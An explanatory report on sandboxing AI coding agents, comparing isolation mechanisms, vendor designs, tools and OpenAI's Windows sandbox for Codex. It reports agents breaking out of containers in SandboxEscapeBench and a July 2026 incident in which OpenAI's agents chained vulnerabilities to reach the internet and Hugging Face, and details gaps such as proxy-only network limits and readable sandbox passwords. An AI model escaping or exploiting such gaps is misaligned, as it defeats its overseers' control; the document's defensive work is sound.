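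Operating-system restrictions and ordinary containers both rely on a shared kernel, which is reasonable when the machine's owner is its only user. They are not enough on their own when anyone with an account can upload code, because one customer could use a kernel flaw to reach the data of all the others.

The task's files and tools can rule out the stronger mechanisms. A developer can't build a Mac app in a Linux microVM, for example. OpenAI makes a broader version of this argument to explain why Codex restricts commands in the user's existing environment. Many developers customize their laptops freely, and reproducing that setup in a container takes work. Compilers and build tools also read libraries and settings from all over the disk, so confining reads to the project folder would break many ordinary jobs.

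Other tasks are better suited to a separate machine. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that "agents break the container model", because they immediately install packages, modify files and start databases. But programs can install packages in a running container, and Docker sells the microVM product he is recommending. His argument is strongest for databases, because an agent that starts them through Docker needs its own Docker service.

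Developers can't rely on approval prompts to handle exceptions if the user can't judge the commands or if the agent runs overnight with nobody watching. In either case, the boundary has to permit everything the task needs and block everything else without a prompt.

An otherwise ideal mechanism may not work on the platform where the agent runs. Sandlock doesn't start on Linux kernels older than 6.12. Windows has neither Seatbelt nor Landlock, and OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex there. Even on Linux, a mechanism may depend on how the machine is configured. GitLab, which hosts software projects, runs its agent's jobs in the sandbox that Anthropic wrote for Claude Code and later published. If a job isn't allowed to create namespaces, the agent runs without the sandbox, and a warning appears in the log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. A team choosing a mechanism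 should check what happens when it can't start, since a successful job doesn't prove that the sandbox was on.

Developers then choose among the remaining mechanisms by comparing their overhead, including start-up time, memory use, and the work of setting up and maintaining the environment. *SideKernel*'s survey suggests that this work bothers users more than start-up time or memory use.

### Anthropic's three designs

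Anthropic chose a different mechanism for each of three products: gVisor for claude.ai, operating-system restrictions for Claude Code and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork. Its account of these choices is useful because they differed even though the company and the family of models were the same.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | gVisor container | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Virtual machine |
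| Where code runs | Anthropic's servers | The developer's machine | The office worker's machine |
| What a compromised agent can damage | A temporary container | The local project folder | The mounted folder |
| Must the user understand commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Isolation overhead | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

When Claude runs code for a claude.ai user, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, not the user's computer. Anthropic therefore has to protect its servers and isolate customers from one another. It gives each session a temporary file system, so very little is at risk, but Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's disk. Most of the work before launch was conventional security, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services. Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code and doesn't explain why it preferred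 it to a microVM. Either would have met the requirement to isolate customers.

Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, shell and network to be of much use. Its users can generally read shell commands, so Anthropic launched it with a rule that Claude could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and became inattentive, so Anthropic added a sandbox, which reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic also published the sandbox's code so that outsiders could audit it.

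Claude Cowork does office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to evaluate a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. It concluded that these users need a boundary that is always on and makes no exceptions. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could agree to run a command unprotected. (Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop to the host.)

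Anthropic's general rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. This explains why Cowork's boundary has no exceptions, but not why it is a virtual machine. An administrator could also lock a Seatbelt profile to prevent exceptions. A virtual machine has advantages beyond this because it doesn't contain the user's other files unless someone mounts them, and it gives the agent a Linux environment on both macOS and Windows.

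The rule also assumes that people who can judge a command will do so, but Anthropic's usage data casts doubt on this. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. They watch for the agent going off course, which gets harder as commands get longer and several agents run at once. Developers' expertise is therefore a reason to allow exceptions, but relying on those exceptions because developers are experts is hard to justify.

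Anthropic has also tried handing approvals to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

### What NVIDIA requires and recommends

The NVIDIA AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, approaches the choice from the controls an agent needs. NVIDIA calls these controls mandatory:

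- Block network access except to known destinations.
- Block writes outside the project folder.
- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

It recommends six more:

- Block reads outside the project folder.
- Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel.
- Ask for approval each time an action would break the rules, instead of remembering an earlier answer.
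- Keep secrets out of the agent's environment and supply them only where needed.
- Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly, so that code and secrets don't accumulate.

Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with a proxy, can enforce every limit on NVIDIA's mandatory list, so none of them requires a container or virtual machine. NVIDIA does insist that the operating system, not the harness, enforce these limits.

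Rules on writing files matter as well as rules on stealing data, because a file write can give an attacker lasting control. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` every time it starts. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect private data to an attacker, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` may run whenever the developer types `python`. Configuration files inside the project need protection too, because a malicious change to one can affect everybody who downloads the repository. NVIDIA would let only the user edit these files, by hand, and would not let the user approve an edit by the agent.

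Few developers could work with one fixed list, so NVIDIA suggests applying the policy in tiers:

1. The company forbids access to critical files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent may read and write in the project folder without asking, except for configuration files.
3. The policy permits particular exceptions, such as reading one SSH key for GitLab.
4. Everything else is refused unless the user approves it for that occasion.

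The default settings of Claude Code and Codex are less strict than the recommended ones. Both let commands read most of the disk, and Claude Code asks about a new domain only the first time a command needs it. But the recommendations have drawbacks that NVIDIA says each organisation should weigh for itself. For example, asking every time would bring back some of the prompts that Anthropic's sandbox removed.

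The guidance doesn't cover harm from a model's inaccurate output. A team worried about an agent deleting the wrong files inside the project would need backups or version control, which are on neither list.

### Comparing the tools themselves

Developers often choose between finished products, which combine a mechanism with a policy and a user interface. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the security services company Kudelski Security, compares four of them: nono, OpenShell, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox. Two of these tools rely on restrictions within a kernel and two give the agent its own kernel, so the comparison covers both sides of the main choice.

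The mechanisms and practical details below come from *SideKernel*, Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) and NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), which is marketing for OpenShell.

| Tool | Mechanism | Practical detail |
|---|---|---|
| nono | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock on Linux | Works on Windows only through WSL2, which runs a real Linux kernel there |
| OpenShell | Landlock and seccomp, with a local Docker gateway | Two commands install it and start an agent |
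| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | The user can change the list of permitted domains while the agent runs |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | Built mainly for agents that other programs control |

Which tool is better depends on more than its mechanism. A microVM protects the host from an agent, but the agent can still use any key inside the microVM. nono shares the host's kernel but keeps credentials outside the sandbox and can give each tool its own narrower permissions. For an agent with access to a production database, these controls may matter more than a separate kernel.

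The scale described in TechRadar gives separate scores from 0 to 4 to seven parts of a sandbox: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions and logging. A buyer can then see when a product has excellent isolation but handles credentials badly, which a single grade could hide.

Test results are also a reason not to choose by mechanism alone. In *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting reported trying six types of attack on four sandboxes: Claude Code's, nono and two of its own, one of them container-based. The test project contained a `.env` file full of API keys. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, although all of them did better than no sandbox. Keys stored in the project are hard for any mechanism to protect, because the agent's commands normally need access to that folder. TNG had an interest in the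 outcome, but it reported its own products' failures too.

### Light restrictions or a separate kernel?

The case for light restrictions is that most harm comes from ordinary file and network operations. The phishing exercise, the Cowork upload and the startup flaws in Claude Code involved no kernel flaw, and Cowork's separate kernel did not stop the upload. A developer with a limited security budget would do better to spend it on getting the list of paths and domains right.

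Light restrictions also leave the developer's tools where they are, so people have less reason to switch the restrictions off. They start faster than containers and microVMs, so they suit short commands.

Those who prefer separate kernels reply that this record mostly reflects agents that weren't trying to get out. *SideKernel* assumes that the agent is hostile and fully controls its sandbox, whether because of prompt injection or the model's own error. Under that assumption, any flaw in a shared kernel could let the agent escape. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* points to recent Linux flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator, and concludes that containers may not be enough. In SandboxEscapeBench's tests, recent models usually broke out of containers with a planted weakness, which shows that models can exploit such flaws once they exist.

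*SideKernel* also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a chain of vulnerabilities to reach the internet. The incident is strong evidence of what agents are capable of. But those agents were taking a hacking test, so it is weak evidence about how often a coding agent will attack its kernel during normal work, such as fixing a bug.

Part of a microVM's practical advantage comes from leaving credentials unmounted, not from its kernel. An agent inside a microVM can't read an SSH key that nobody mounted. A developer can protect the key equally well with a container that lacks it, or with a Seatbelt rule that makes it unreadable. A fair comparison would therefore set a microVM against a light sandbox with credentials blocked, not against one with its default settings. *SideKernel* says that comparing Seatbelt with a microVM depends on the threat and deserves its own study.

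Light restrictions make more sense if the machine has one user, its kernel gets updates quickly, the task depends on tools installed there and a person is nearby. A separate kernel is worth the trouble if strangers supply the code, the agent runs unattended for hours, the model is good at hacking or the host has access to production systems. A reliable count of real incidents would help developers decide. If kernel attacks turned up in ordinary coding sessions, the case for light restrictions would be considerably weaker.

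### How many people use a sandbox?

For *SideKernel*, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 (38.2%) currently ran their agent in an isolated environment, while 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so.

Among the 33 current and former users, these were the most common complaints:

| Difficulty | People |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, settings and logins again | 8 |
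| Getting local servers and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slow performance | 4 |

Slowness ranks below all the problems of recreating a working environment. Most current users had chosen Docker Sandboxes or a full virtual machine, which separate the agent from the developer's existing set-up. Light restrictions avoid many of these difficulties, though the survey didn't compare satisfaction by mechanism. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, and six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

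Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one and 11 didn't know of a good option, so usability was often not the problem. Seven said that the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient. Counting those seven as current users would raise the share of users to 33 of 68, or 48.5%, so the share depends partly on what people count as a sandbox. But those seven may not all have been protected, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

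Prasakis warns that the survey was informal and doesn't support general conclusions. He recruited people through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums. A third of the coding-agent users worked in security, so he expects adoption outside the survey to be considerably lower than 38.2%.

A weaker boundary can stop more harmful actions overall if more people use it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one boundary stops 99% of harmful actions but only 40% of people use it. If users and non-users face the same risks, it stops 0.99 × 0.40 = 39.6% of all harmful actions. A weaker boundary that stops 95% and is used by 90% of people stops 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. At 40% adoption, even a perfect boundary would stop only 40%. The weaker boundary stops more than the 99% one once about 42% of people use it.

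This argument applies when users decide for themselves whether to use the sandbox. If a company can require it on every machine, adoption is 100% with either boundary. The weaker boundary then lets through 5% of harmful actions, five times as many as the stronger one. Defaults and administrator settings therefore affect both how many people use a mechanism and which mechanism is best.

Several developers are trying to make stronger isolation easier to adopt. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) releases three prototypes that leave the agent on the host but run each of its commands in a Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. The simplest takes two commands to start. The approach may suit people who already like their agent's set-up, but it would still not work for projects that depend on Mac tools.

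### A local coding assistant

Suppose a developer wants an agent's help with a web shop on her own Mac. She needs to protect her SSH key, her cloud credentials and the project. Nobody else uses the machine, and she can read shell commands. None of this rules out light restrictions, and a separate environment would be inconvenient because her tools are already installed on the Mac.

The developer's coding agent has a built-in Seatbelt sandbox, which is a sensible choice, but she should change some defaults. She should block reads of `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, allow access only to the package registries she needs, and make the agent stop if the sandbox can't start. GitLab already blocks reads of `~/.ssh`, using the same sandboxing software as Claude Code. She may then have to run `git push` herself, but keeping her SSH key away from every test script is worth the inconvenience.

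Her choice should change if she starts leaving the agent alone overnight or opening strangers' projects, or if her laptop can reach production servers, which Fedora Magazine warns that agents are good at exploring with `kubectl` and SSH. The web shop will probably run on Linux anyway, so a microVM becomes practical. Fedora's method starts a microVM on Linux with almost the same commands as a container. However, the default memory can be too small, the microVM starts as an administrator whatever the configuration says, and older versions have a bug that stops the Enter key from working in the agent.

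### A hosted service that runs strangers' code

Suppose a company lets customers upload a spreadsheet and have an agent write Python to analyse it. The company has to protect its servers and every customer's data. It can't use approval prompts, because the customer who clicks "approve" may be the attacker. Strangers share the hardware, so the realistic choices are gVisor and virtual machines.

Commercial services use both microVMs and containers. Amazon uses Firecracker microVMs for its services that run customers' code, and *SideKernel* lists the agent-hosting services E2B and Vercel Sandbox as microVM users. In a review of 14 sandboxes, Pillar Security reports that Modal runs more than 20,000 gVisor containers. The review gives start-up times of about 150 milliseconds for E2B's microVMs and 90 for Daytona's containers, a difference few customers would notice while waiting for a model to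 respond.

A microVM is the better choice if customers need unusual Linux features or their own Docker service. gVisor is attractive if the company rents servers without hardware virtualisation, or if memory use varies widely between sessions. With either, each session should get a fresh sandbox, none of the company's credentials and very limited network access.

Resource limits matter more on a server that strangers can use than on a laptop, since a stranger may try to use up the server's memory. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock's own limits are adequate for buggy code, but that cgroups, the kernel's system for limiting resources, are stronger against an attacker.

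The company may prefer to rent both the sandboxes and the infrastructure they run on. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a service that runs coding agents in microVMs on Docker's infrastructure. In Cloudflare's *Gli agenti hanno i propri computer con Sandboxes disponibile al pubblico*, the design company Figma says it runs untrusted code from agents and users in Cloudflare's containers. Cloudflare puts idle sandboxes to sleep and wakes them on request, so customers don't pay for unused processors. A buyer should still ask which kernel each customer's code runs on, because the term "container" doesn't specify this.

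### A support agent that only calls company services

A third company has an agent that answers customers' questions. It can look up an order, change a delivery address and issue a refund, all through the company's existing web services. It has no shell, and it can't open files or run code that the model writes.

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, argues that "sandbox" means little for an agent like this, because ordinary web services carry out all its actions and the company already knows how to secure them. Running the agent in a virtual machine would not prevent a wrongful refund, because issuing refunds is part of what the agent is meant to do.

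The refund service therefore has to enforce the limit. It could refuse refunds above $100, or more than one per order. It should also take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model's output. Otherwise, a customer could persuade the model to ask for somebody else's order, which would be the confused deputy problem again. The harness should run like any other web application, with network access only to the model and these services.

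If the company later lets the agent run Python to analyse a customer's usage data, that tool needs the same isolation as the spreadsheet service, but the other tools can stay as they are. Octopus Deploy cites several companies that already separate agents this way, with the model and harness in one place and the code the agent runs in a disposable sandbox.

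## Why did OpenAI build its own sandbox for Codex on Windows?

OpenAI built its own sandbox because it judged that none of the isolation features in Windows suited a coding agent. The first version ran without administrator rights but could not reliably block network access. OpenAI then accepted the need for administrator rights and redesigned the sandbox around separate user accounts and the Windows firewall.

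When Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, he writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Users either approved nearly every command, including those that only read files, or gave Codex full access. OpenAI wanted the same default policy as on macOS and Linux, with broad read access, writes only in the project, and no network access.

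Users could also run Codex inside WSL2, Windows's built-in Linux environment, and use the Linux sandbox there, an option Wiesen leaves out. Codex prompted Windows users to install WSL until November 2025, according to OpenAI's published commit history (the dated record of code changes). But WSL2 suits people who already work with Linux tools, and it can be slow with projects stored in the Windows file system.

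### The Windows mechanisms that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer is Windows's native sandbox for applications. A developer lists in advance what an app needs to access, and Windows blocks everything else. This appealed to OpenAI because the operating system enforces the boundary. But Codex starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model calls, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need to access.

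Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that starts with a fresh Windows desktop and deletes everything in it when the session ends. It has a stronger boundary than AppContainer and runs far more software. However, the user's project and tools are on the host, so OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and pass files in and out. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so OpenAI would still have needed another sandbox for those users.

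Mandatory Integrity Control gives every process and file a trust level, such as low, medium or high. A process can't write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the file's ordinary permissions allow it. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and marked the project folder as low too. Windows would then have blocked writes to ordinary files elsewhere, without requiring administrator rights.

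The label would let every low-integrity process on the machine write to the project, not just Codex. These are the least trusted processes on Windows, and an attacker who controlled one could alter source code that the developer later runs with full permissions.

### How the first prototype limited file writes

OpenAI wanted its own design to work without administrator rights, so that anyone could use it and nobody would face extra prompts. The prototype relied on several standard parts of Windows:

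- A **security identifier**, or SID, is the identity that Windows attaches permissions to. Users, groups and login sessions all have SIDs, and a program can create a synthetic SID that belongs to no real user.
- An **access control list**, or ACL, states which SIDs may read, change or run a particular file or folder.
- A **token** records a running process's identity and privileges.

Codex gives each command a write-restricted token, which contains an extra list of SIDs. A write then has to pass two checks: the user who runs the process must have permission to make it, and so must at least one SID on the extra list. Wiesen describes the procedure like this:

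1. Setup creates a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`.
2. It gives that SID permission to write in the project folder and any other folders the user has made writable.
3. It denies the same SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project.
4. Codex starts each command with a write-restricted token. The extra list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users.

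Suppose the altered test script from the earlier example runs under this token. It can write `build\cart.js`, because both the developer and `sandbox-write` have permission. If it tries to change a file in the developer's Documents folder, the first check passes but the second normally fails, because no SID on the extra list has permission. Reading requires only the first check, so the script can read the developer's SSH key.

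The synthetic SID avoids the problem with integrity levels because only Codex's commands carry it. But the Everyone entry created another gap, because some folders on a Windows machine let all users write to them, and in those folders Everyone alone is enough to pass the second check. OpenAI warned volunteers about this in its call for testers, *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*.

On 20 November 2025 OpenAI patched the gap by adding a rule to such folders that denies its own SID write access. Windows applies denials before permissions, so the write now fails. But Codex first has to find the folders, and OpenAI had capped the search at two seconds to avoid delaying users. OpenAI's user guide, *Windows*, still tells people who see a warning about these folders that the sandbox can't fully protect the folders.

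The commit history also shows a more basic mistake. Codex stored its synthetic SIDs in a file inside the project, where a sandboxed command could overwrite it and weaken the sandbox. OpenAI moved the file on 17 November. Anderson's requirement of a tamper-proof check was meant to rule out this sort of error.

### Why the prototype only discouraged network use

Without administrator rights, OpenAI generally couldn't add rules to Windows Firewall. Instead, it tried to make common tools fail by changing the environment variables each command receives. One variable pointed programs to a proxy at a local address where nothing was listening. Another made Git's SSH connections exit immediately. Codex also put a folder of fake `ssh` and `scp` programs ahead of the real ones.

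These changes stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, such as package installs, but not programs that ignored the variables and opened their own connections. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and considers it too risky because harmless programs would bypass it by accident and malicious ones could do so easily.

Administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem. Windows Firewall can select traffic in several ways, and none of them fitted the prototype:

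- **By program:** A rule for `codex.exe` would miss the Git and Python processes that Codex starts. A rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs.
- **By user:** The agent's commands ran as the developer, so this rule would cut off the developer too.
- **By port or address:** Blocking port 443, which most web traffic uses, would block it for other programs as well, and the agent could still use other ports.
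- **By a SID on the token's extra list:** This would have picked out exactly the right processes, but Windows Firewall doesn't support it.

Wiesen lists other drawbacks of the prototype. Setting permissions on a large project can be slow, and the changes stay on the user's disk. A new policy may require setting them all again, whereas on macOS Codex can generate a different Seatbelt profile. OpenAI was willing to accept these drawbacks, but not the weak network limit.

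### What separate user accounts made possible

The firewall can block traffic from a specific user account, so OpenAI's redesigned sandbox creates two local accounts for the agent's commands, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account. Commands still get a write-restricted token with the same kinds of SID on the extra list, which preserves most of the prototype's file protection.

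Creating accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, which Codex now requests during setup. OpenAI calls this the elevated sandbox and the older design the unelevated one. By giving up its early requirement, OpenAI got a network limit that covers every process a command starts and doesn't depend on those processes cooperating. The two designs treat the altered test script as follows:

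| Operation | Unelevated | Elevated |
|---|---|---|
| Read `src\cart.js` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write `build\cart.js` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the SSH key in `.ssh` | Succeeds | Succeeded at first; OpenAI has since excluded the folder |
| Edit a Git hook | Fails | Fails |
| Connect to an unfamiliar server | Fails only if the script obeys the proxy settings | Fails |

OpenAI added a small program, the command runner, to run commands as another user, because Windows would not reliably let `codex.exe`, running as the developer, start a process with a restricted token that belonged to a different account. Codex starts the runner as the sandbox user. The runner then creates a restricted version of its own token and starts the command with it.

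Codex also has to store the passwords of the new accounts. An agent that learned the online account's password could try to start a program as that user and get around the firewall rule. OpenAI encrypted the passwords, but at first only the user who had encrypted them could decrypt them. Setup ran as an administrator and ordinary commands did not, so Codex couldn't read them. In January 2026 OpenAI switched to encryption that any user on the machine can undo. It also moved the file to a folder that the sandbox accounts can't read, and the folder's permissions now keep the passwords from the agent.

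OpenAI still keeps the unelevated sandbox as a fallback, because some companies' laptops don't allow new accounts or firewall changes, and some users decline the administrator prompt. The fallback has the same weak network limit that led to the redesign, so an administrator who relies on network limits should check which sandbox each machine is running.

Users have also reported cases where the sandbox failed to start or didn't apply. *Codex Desktop for Windows*, a report on OpenAI's forum, describes a case where the setup program failed and no commands ran, which is inconvenient but safer than running them unprotected. A more worrying report came from a user who replied to OpenAI's call for testers. After they turned on a feature called `unified_exec`, Codex could write outside the project, and the `whoami` command, which prints the current user's name, showed that commands were running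 under their own account. When they turned the feature off, commands ran under a sandbox account and the writes failed. This is one person's experience with one version, but running `whoami` and attempting a write outside the project takes only a minute on any installation.

### Reports that setup changed too many permissions

By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, which holds documents, settings and keys. The separate sandbox accounts therefore couldn't read files that the developer could, and many ordinary commands would have failed. To fix this, setup gave the accounts permission to read the developer's profile and several system folders.

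Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes a GitHub issue from February 2026 in which users complained about these permissions. The sandbox accounts could read everything under `C:\Users\`, and some users found that Codex had added permissions for these accounts to entire secondary drives. SSH stopped working for some people. One user traced problems with copy-protected video in the Vivaldi browser and with the craft program Cricut Design Space to the permissions Codex had added. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but removing the permissions did. Some of the permissions remained after people uninstalled Codex.

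One complaint is that the agent can read too much, and broad read access is OpenAI's policy on every platform. The other, that Codex altered the computer itself, is specific to Windows. A Seatbelt profile applies to a process and is gone when the process ends, but an ACL entry stays on the disk until somebody removes it, and other programs may react to it.

OpenSSH refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read, and Codex had just created accounts that could read it. OpenAI's code change of 26 February, *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, confirms the problem and links to a GitHub issue about it. Setup now grants the sandbox read access to the profile folder item by item, skipping `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.kube` and seven other folders. OpenAI gave compatibility with OpenSSH as its reason, but the change also protects credentials that sandboxed commands can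 read by default on macOS and Linux.

The fix was incomplete. It stopped Codex from granting new permissions on those folders but did not remove existing ones. If setup can't list the contents of the profile folder, it grants access to the whole folder instead. A fixed list of names also misses keys that people keep elsewhere. In April 2026, OpenAI excluded other folders that a user's SSH settings refer to.

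According to Gadget Hacks, OpenAI replied to the complaints that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and that people who objected could switch to the unelevated sandbox. Anyone who objected to what the agent could read would have been worse off after switching. The unelevated sandbox avoids giving new accounts access to the user's files, but its commands run as the developer, so they can read everything the developer can, including the SSH key, and only the advisory settings limit their internet access.

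Gadget Hacks gets some of the history wrong. It reports that Codex had no sandbox on Windows before March 2026, but OpenAI had added the prototype as an option on 30 October 2025 and the elevated version in December. It also found no confirmation that OpenAI had narrowed read access, although the February change did so for ten folders. Its reports of leftover permissions may still be right, since no commits up to early March deal with uninstalling Codex.

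### How far OpenAI's own account can be trusted

Wiesen is a good source for what OpenAI considered and why it chose as it did, since he worked on the sandbox and admits that some early ideas were dead ends. The commit history was written during the work, so hindsight could not have shaped it, and it supports his order of events. But it doesn't give a reason for the redesign, so Wiesen is the only source for the claim that the network limit forced the redesign.

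His account also simplifies what happened. He says the first prototype protected `.git` and `.agents`, but OpenAI added protection for `.git` almost four weeks after the prototype, and for `.agents` only in February 2026, when the redesign was already the default. He doesn't discuss the gap left by the Everyone group. He explains why the sandbox accounts needed extra read permissions, but doesn't mention that those permissions stopped SSH from working for some users.

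Although this sandbox is called a prototype, OpenAI released it to users. From 18 November 2025, Codex prompted Windows users to turn it on when they chose its more automatic mode. People outside OpenAI were therefore using a network limit that Wiesen considers too risky, and OpenAI didn't start offering them the elevated version until January.

Wiesen also doesn't show how well either design withstands an attack. The prototype came with basic tests, including some for blocked network access, but any program that opened its own connection could get past the block. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* summarises his post without testing the sandbox. Wiesen gives no figures for how long setup takes or how many users end up with the weaker version, though OpenAI is best placed to know both.

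It is hard to tell how much OpenAI learned from building the prototype. Wiesen writes that the team wanted to use Windows Firewall from the start and knew that it required administrator rights. OpenAI changed its mind only about whether it could do without the firewall. The prototype may have prompted that change, but a careful review of the design on paper could have raised the same objection, because programs that ignore proxy settings were already well known in 2025.

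## Should the limits be chosen before or after the first prototype is tested?

Developers should set strict outer limits on an agent before they first run it, and write the detailed list of permissions after they have watched it work. Much of the disagreement about the order comes from treating these two decisions as one.

### The case for choosing first

Testing an unfinished agent has real effects. A prototype that a developer runs in her usual terminal has the same access a finished product would, and she knows less about how it will behave. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, makes a similar point about research, where models in development may not have completed their safety training.

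Broad access is also hard to take back. Suppose the prototype reads a database password from the developer's environment. A colleague writes a tool that uses the password, and somebody else schedules the agent to run every night with that tool. When the team later removes the password, the tool and the nightly job stop working, and the team has to either rebuild them or make an exception, which is quicker.

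OpenAI had this problem on a large scale in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it raised the security standard for its training and testing environments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each job before letting it resume, and removed possibly vulnerable shared services. In August, OpenAI said that many jobs involving Astra, its newest model, would stay paused until it had moved them to stricter environments. The work was expensive and delayed research.

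This shows that adding limits late can cost a lot, but not that adding them earlier would have cost less. Ziv Karliner, who argues in his SC Media column that security should be treated as part of the cost of deployment, concedes that nobody knows what preventing the incident would have cost. OpenAI was also converting whole research clusters in an emergency, whereas a team with one prototype has far less to convert.

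### The case for testing first

Before the first prototype is tested, a developer can only guess what the agent will need. She can guess that a coding agent will need the project folder and a package registry. She is less likely to guess that one of the project's tests starts a browser, or that the compiler reads a settings file outside that folder. Wang and Zheng point out that a fixed policy has to exist before the agent decides what to run, although the safe policy often depends on that decision.

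If limits chosen before testing are too strict, they block ordinary work, and people stop using a sandbox that seems more trouble than it's worth, as most of the former users in Prasakis's survey had. Without the sandbox, the agent has more access than a looser policy would have given it.

A guess that is too generous is harder to notice because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of lists of prohibitions, nobody complains about access that should have been refused. A team that permits all of `*.amazonaws.com` to get a prototype running may never find out that the agent needed only one storage address.

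The mechanism can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic says it designed all three of its agent products gradually, as it worked out how much the agent needed to be able to do and how often users should have to step in. For example, it later moved Claude Cowork's main loop out of its virtual machine.

### Three decisions that people treat as one

| Decision | What it settles | What the developer needs to know | When to make it |
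|---|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary for tests | The worst that a test could do | What must not come to harm | Before the first run |
| Detailed policy | Which files, programs and services the agent may use | What its tasks require | After the first tests |
| Release mechanism | What makes forbidden actions fail for real users | The platforms, the users and the kinds of rule in the policy | Narrow it down early, settle it before final testing |

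Most of the conflict between choosing limits early and choosing them late disappears if the outer boundary and the detailed policy are treated separately. Because a test can be dangerous, there is reason to set the outer boundary before it. A developer can do that without knowing what the agent needs, as long as she knows what she must not lose. Because the agent's needs are still uncertain, there is reason to write the detailed policy later, and waiting is safe if the agent can't reach anything valuable in the meantime.

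Some conflict remains, because the boundary affects what the tests reveal. An agent without internet access may find another way to finish a job, or give up, so the developer doesn't learn which sites it would have used. She can reduce this problem by supplying substitutes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how OpenAI, which now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, built an "offline world" of stored web pages so they could still learn to browse. A smaller team could save the few pages its tests need.

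It is harder to say when a team should choose the release mechanism. If the team waits too long, it may build a harness that the mechanism can't confine. But it knows some requirements from the start, so it can rule out on paper any mechanism that fails one of them. OpenAI, for example, knew before it built its Windows prototype that it wanted to block network access. The team can then choose among the remaining mechanisms once it has a policy to enforce.

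OpenAI now follows a similar order with its own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's training as the model gains access. It set up this process after the July incident, so the process has little track record yet.

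### A procedure for an agent that repairs failing tests

Suppose a team is building an agent to repair failing tests in the code of a web shop. The agent reads the error, edits the source code and runs the tests again until they pass. The team could proceed like this:

1. Set up a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the project, invented customer data and no open network.
2. Run the agent on 20 old failures that people have already fixed, and record what it accesses.
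3. Write a narrower policy from the record, and choose a mechanism that can enforce it.
4. Repeat the 20 repairs under that policy and mechanism.
5. Attempt forbidden actions from inside, and check that they fail.

The harness runs outside the virtual machine and sends commands to it, so the machine doesn't need a connection to the model. It still needs packages, which the team can provide through an internal copy of the package registry. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found a similar arrangement in the container where ChatGPT runs code. Python programs there can't make ordinary internet requests, but the package managers pip and npm can fetch packages through OpenAI's internal proxies.

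The team also leaves a decoy SSH key in the usual place. The key opens nothing, so the agent can do no harm by reading it, and the record will show if it does. Anthropic similarly advises running unreviewed outside tools on fake data first.

On Linux, the team can record the agent's actions with `strace`, a program that lists the system calls a process and its children make. The recorder should run under a separate account so the agent can't stop it or edit its output. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for its own training runs, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

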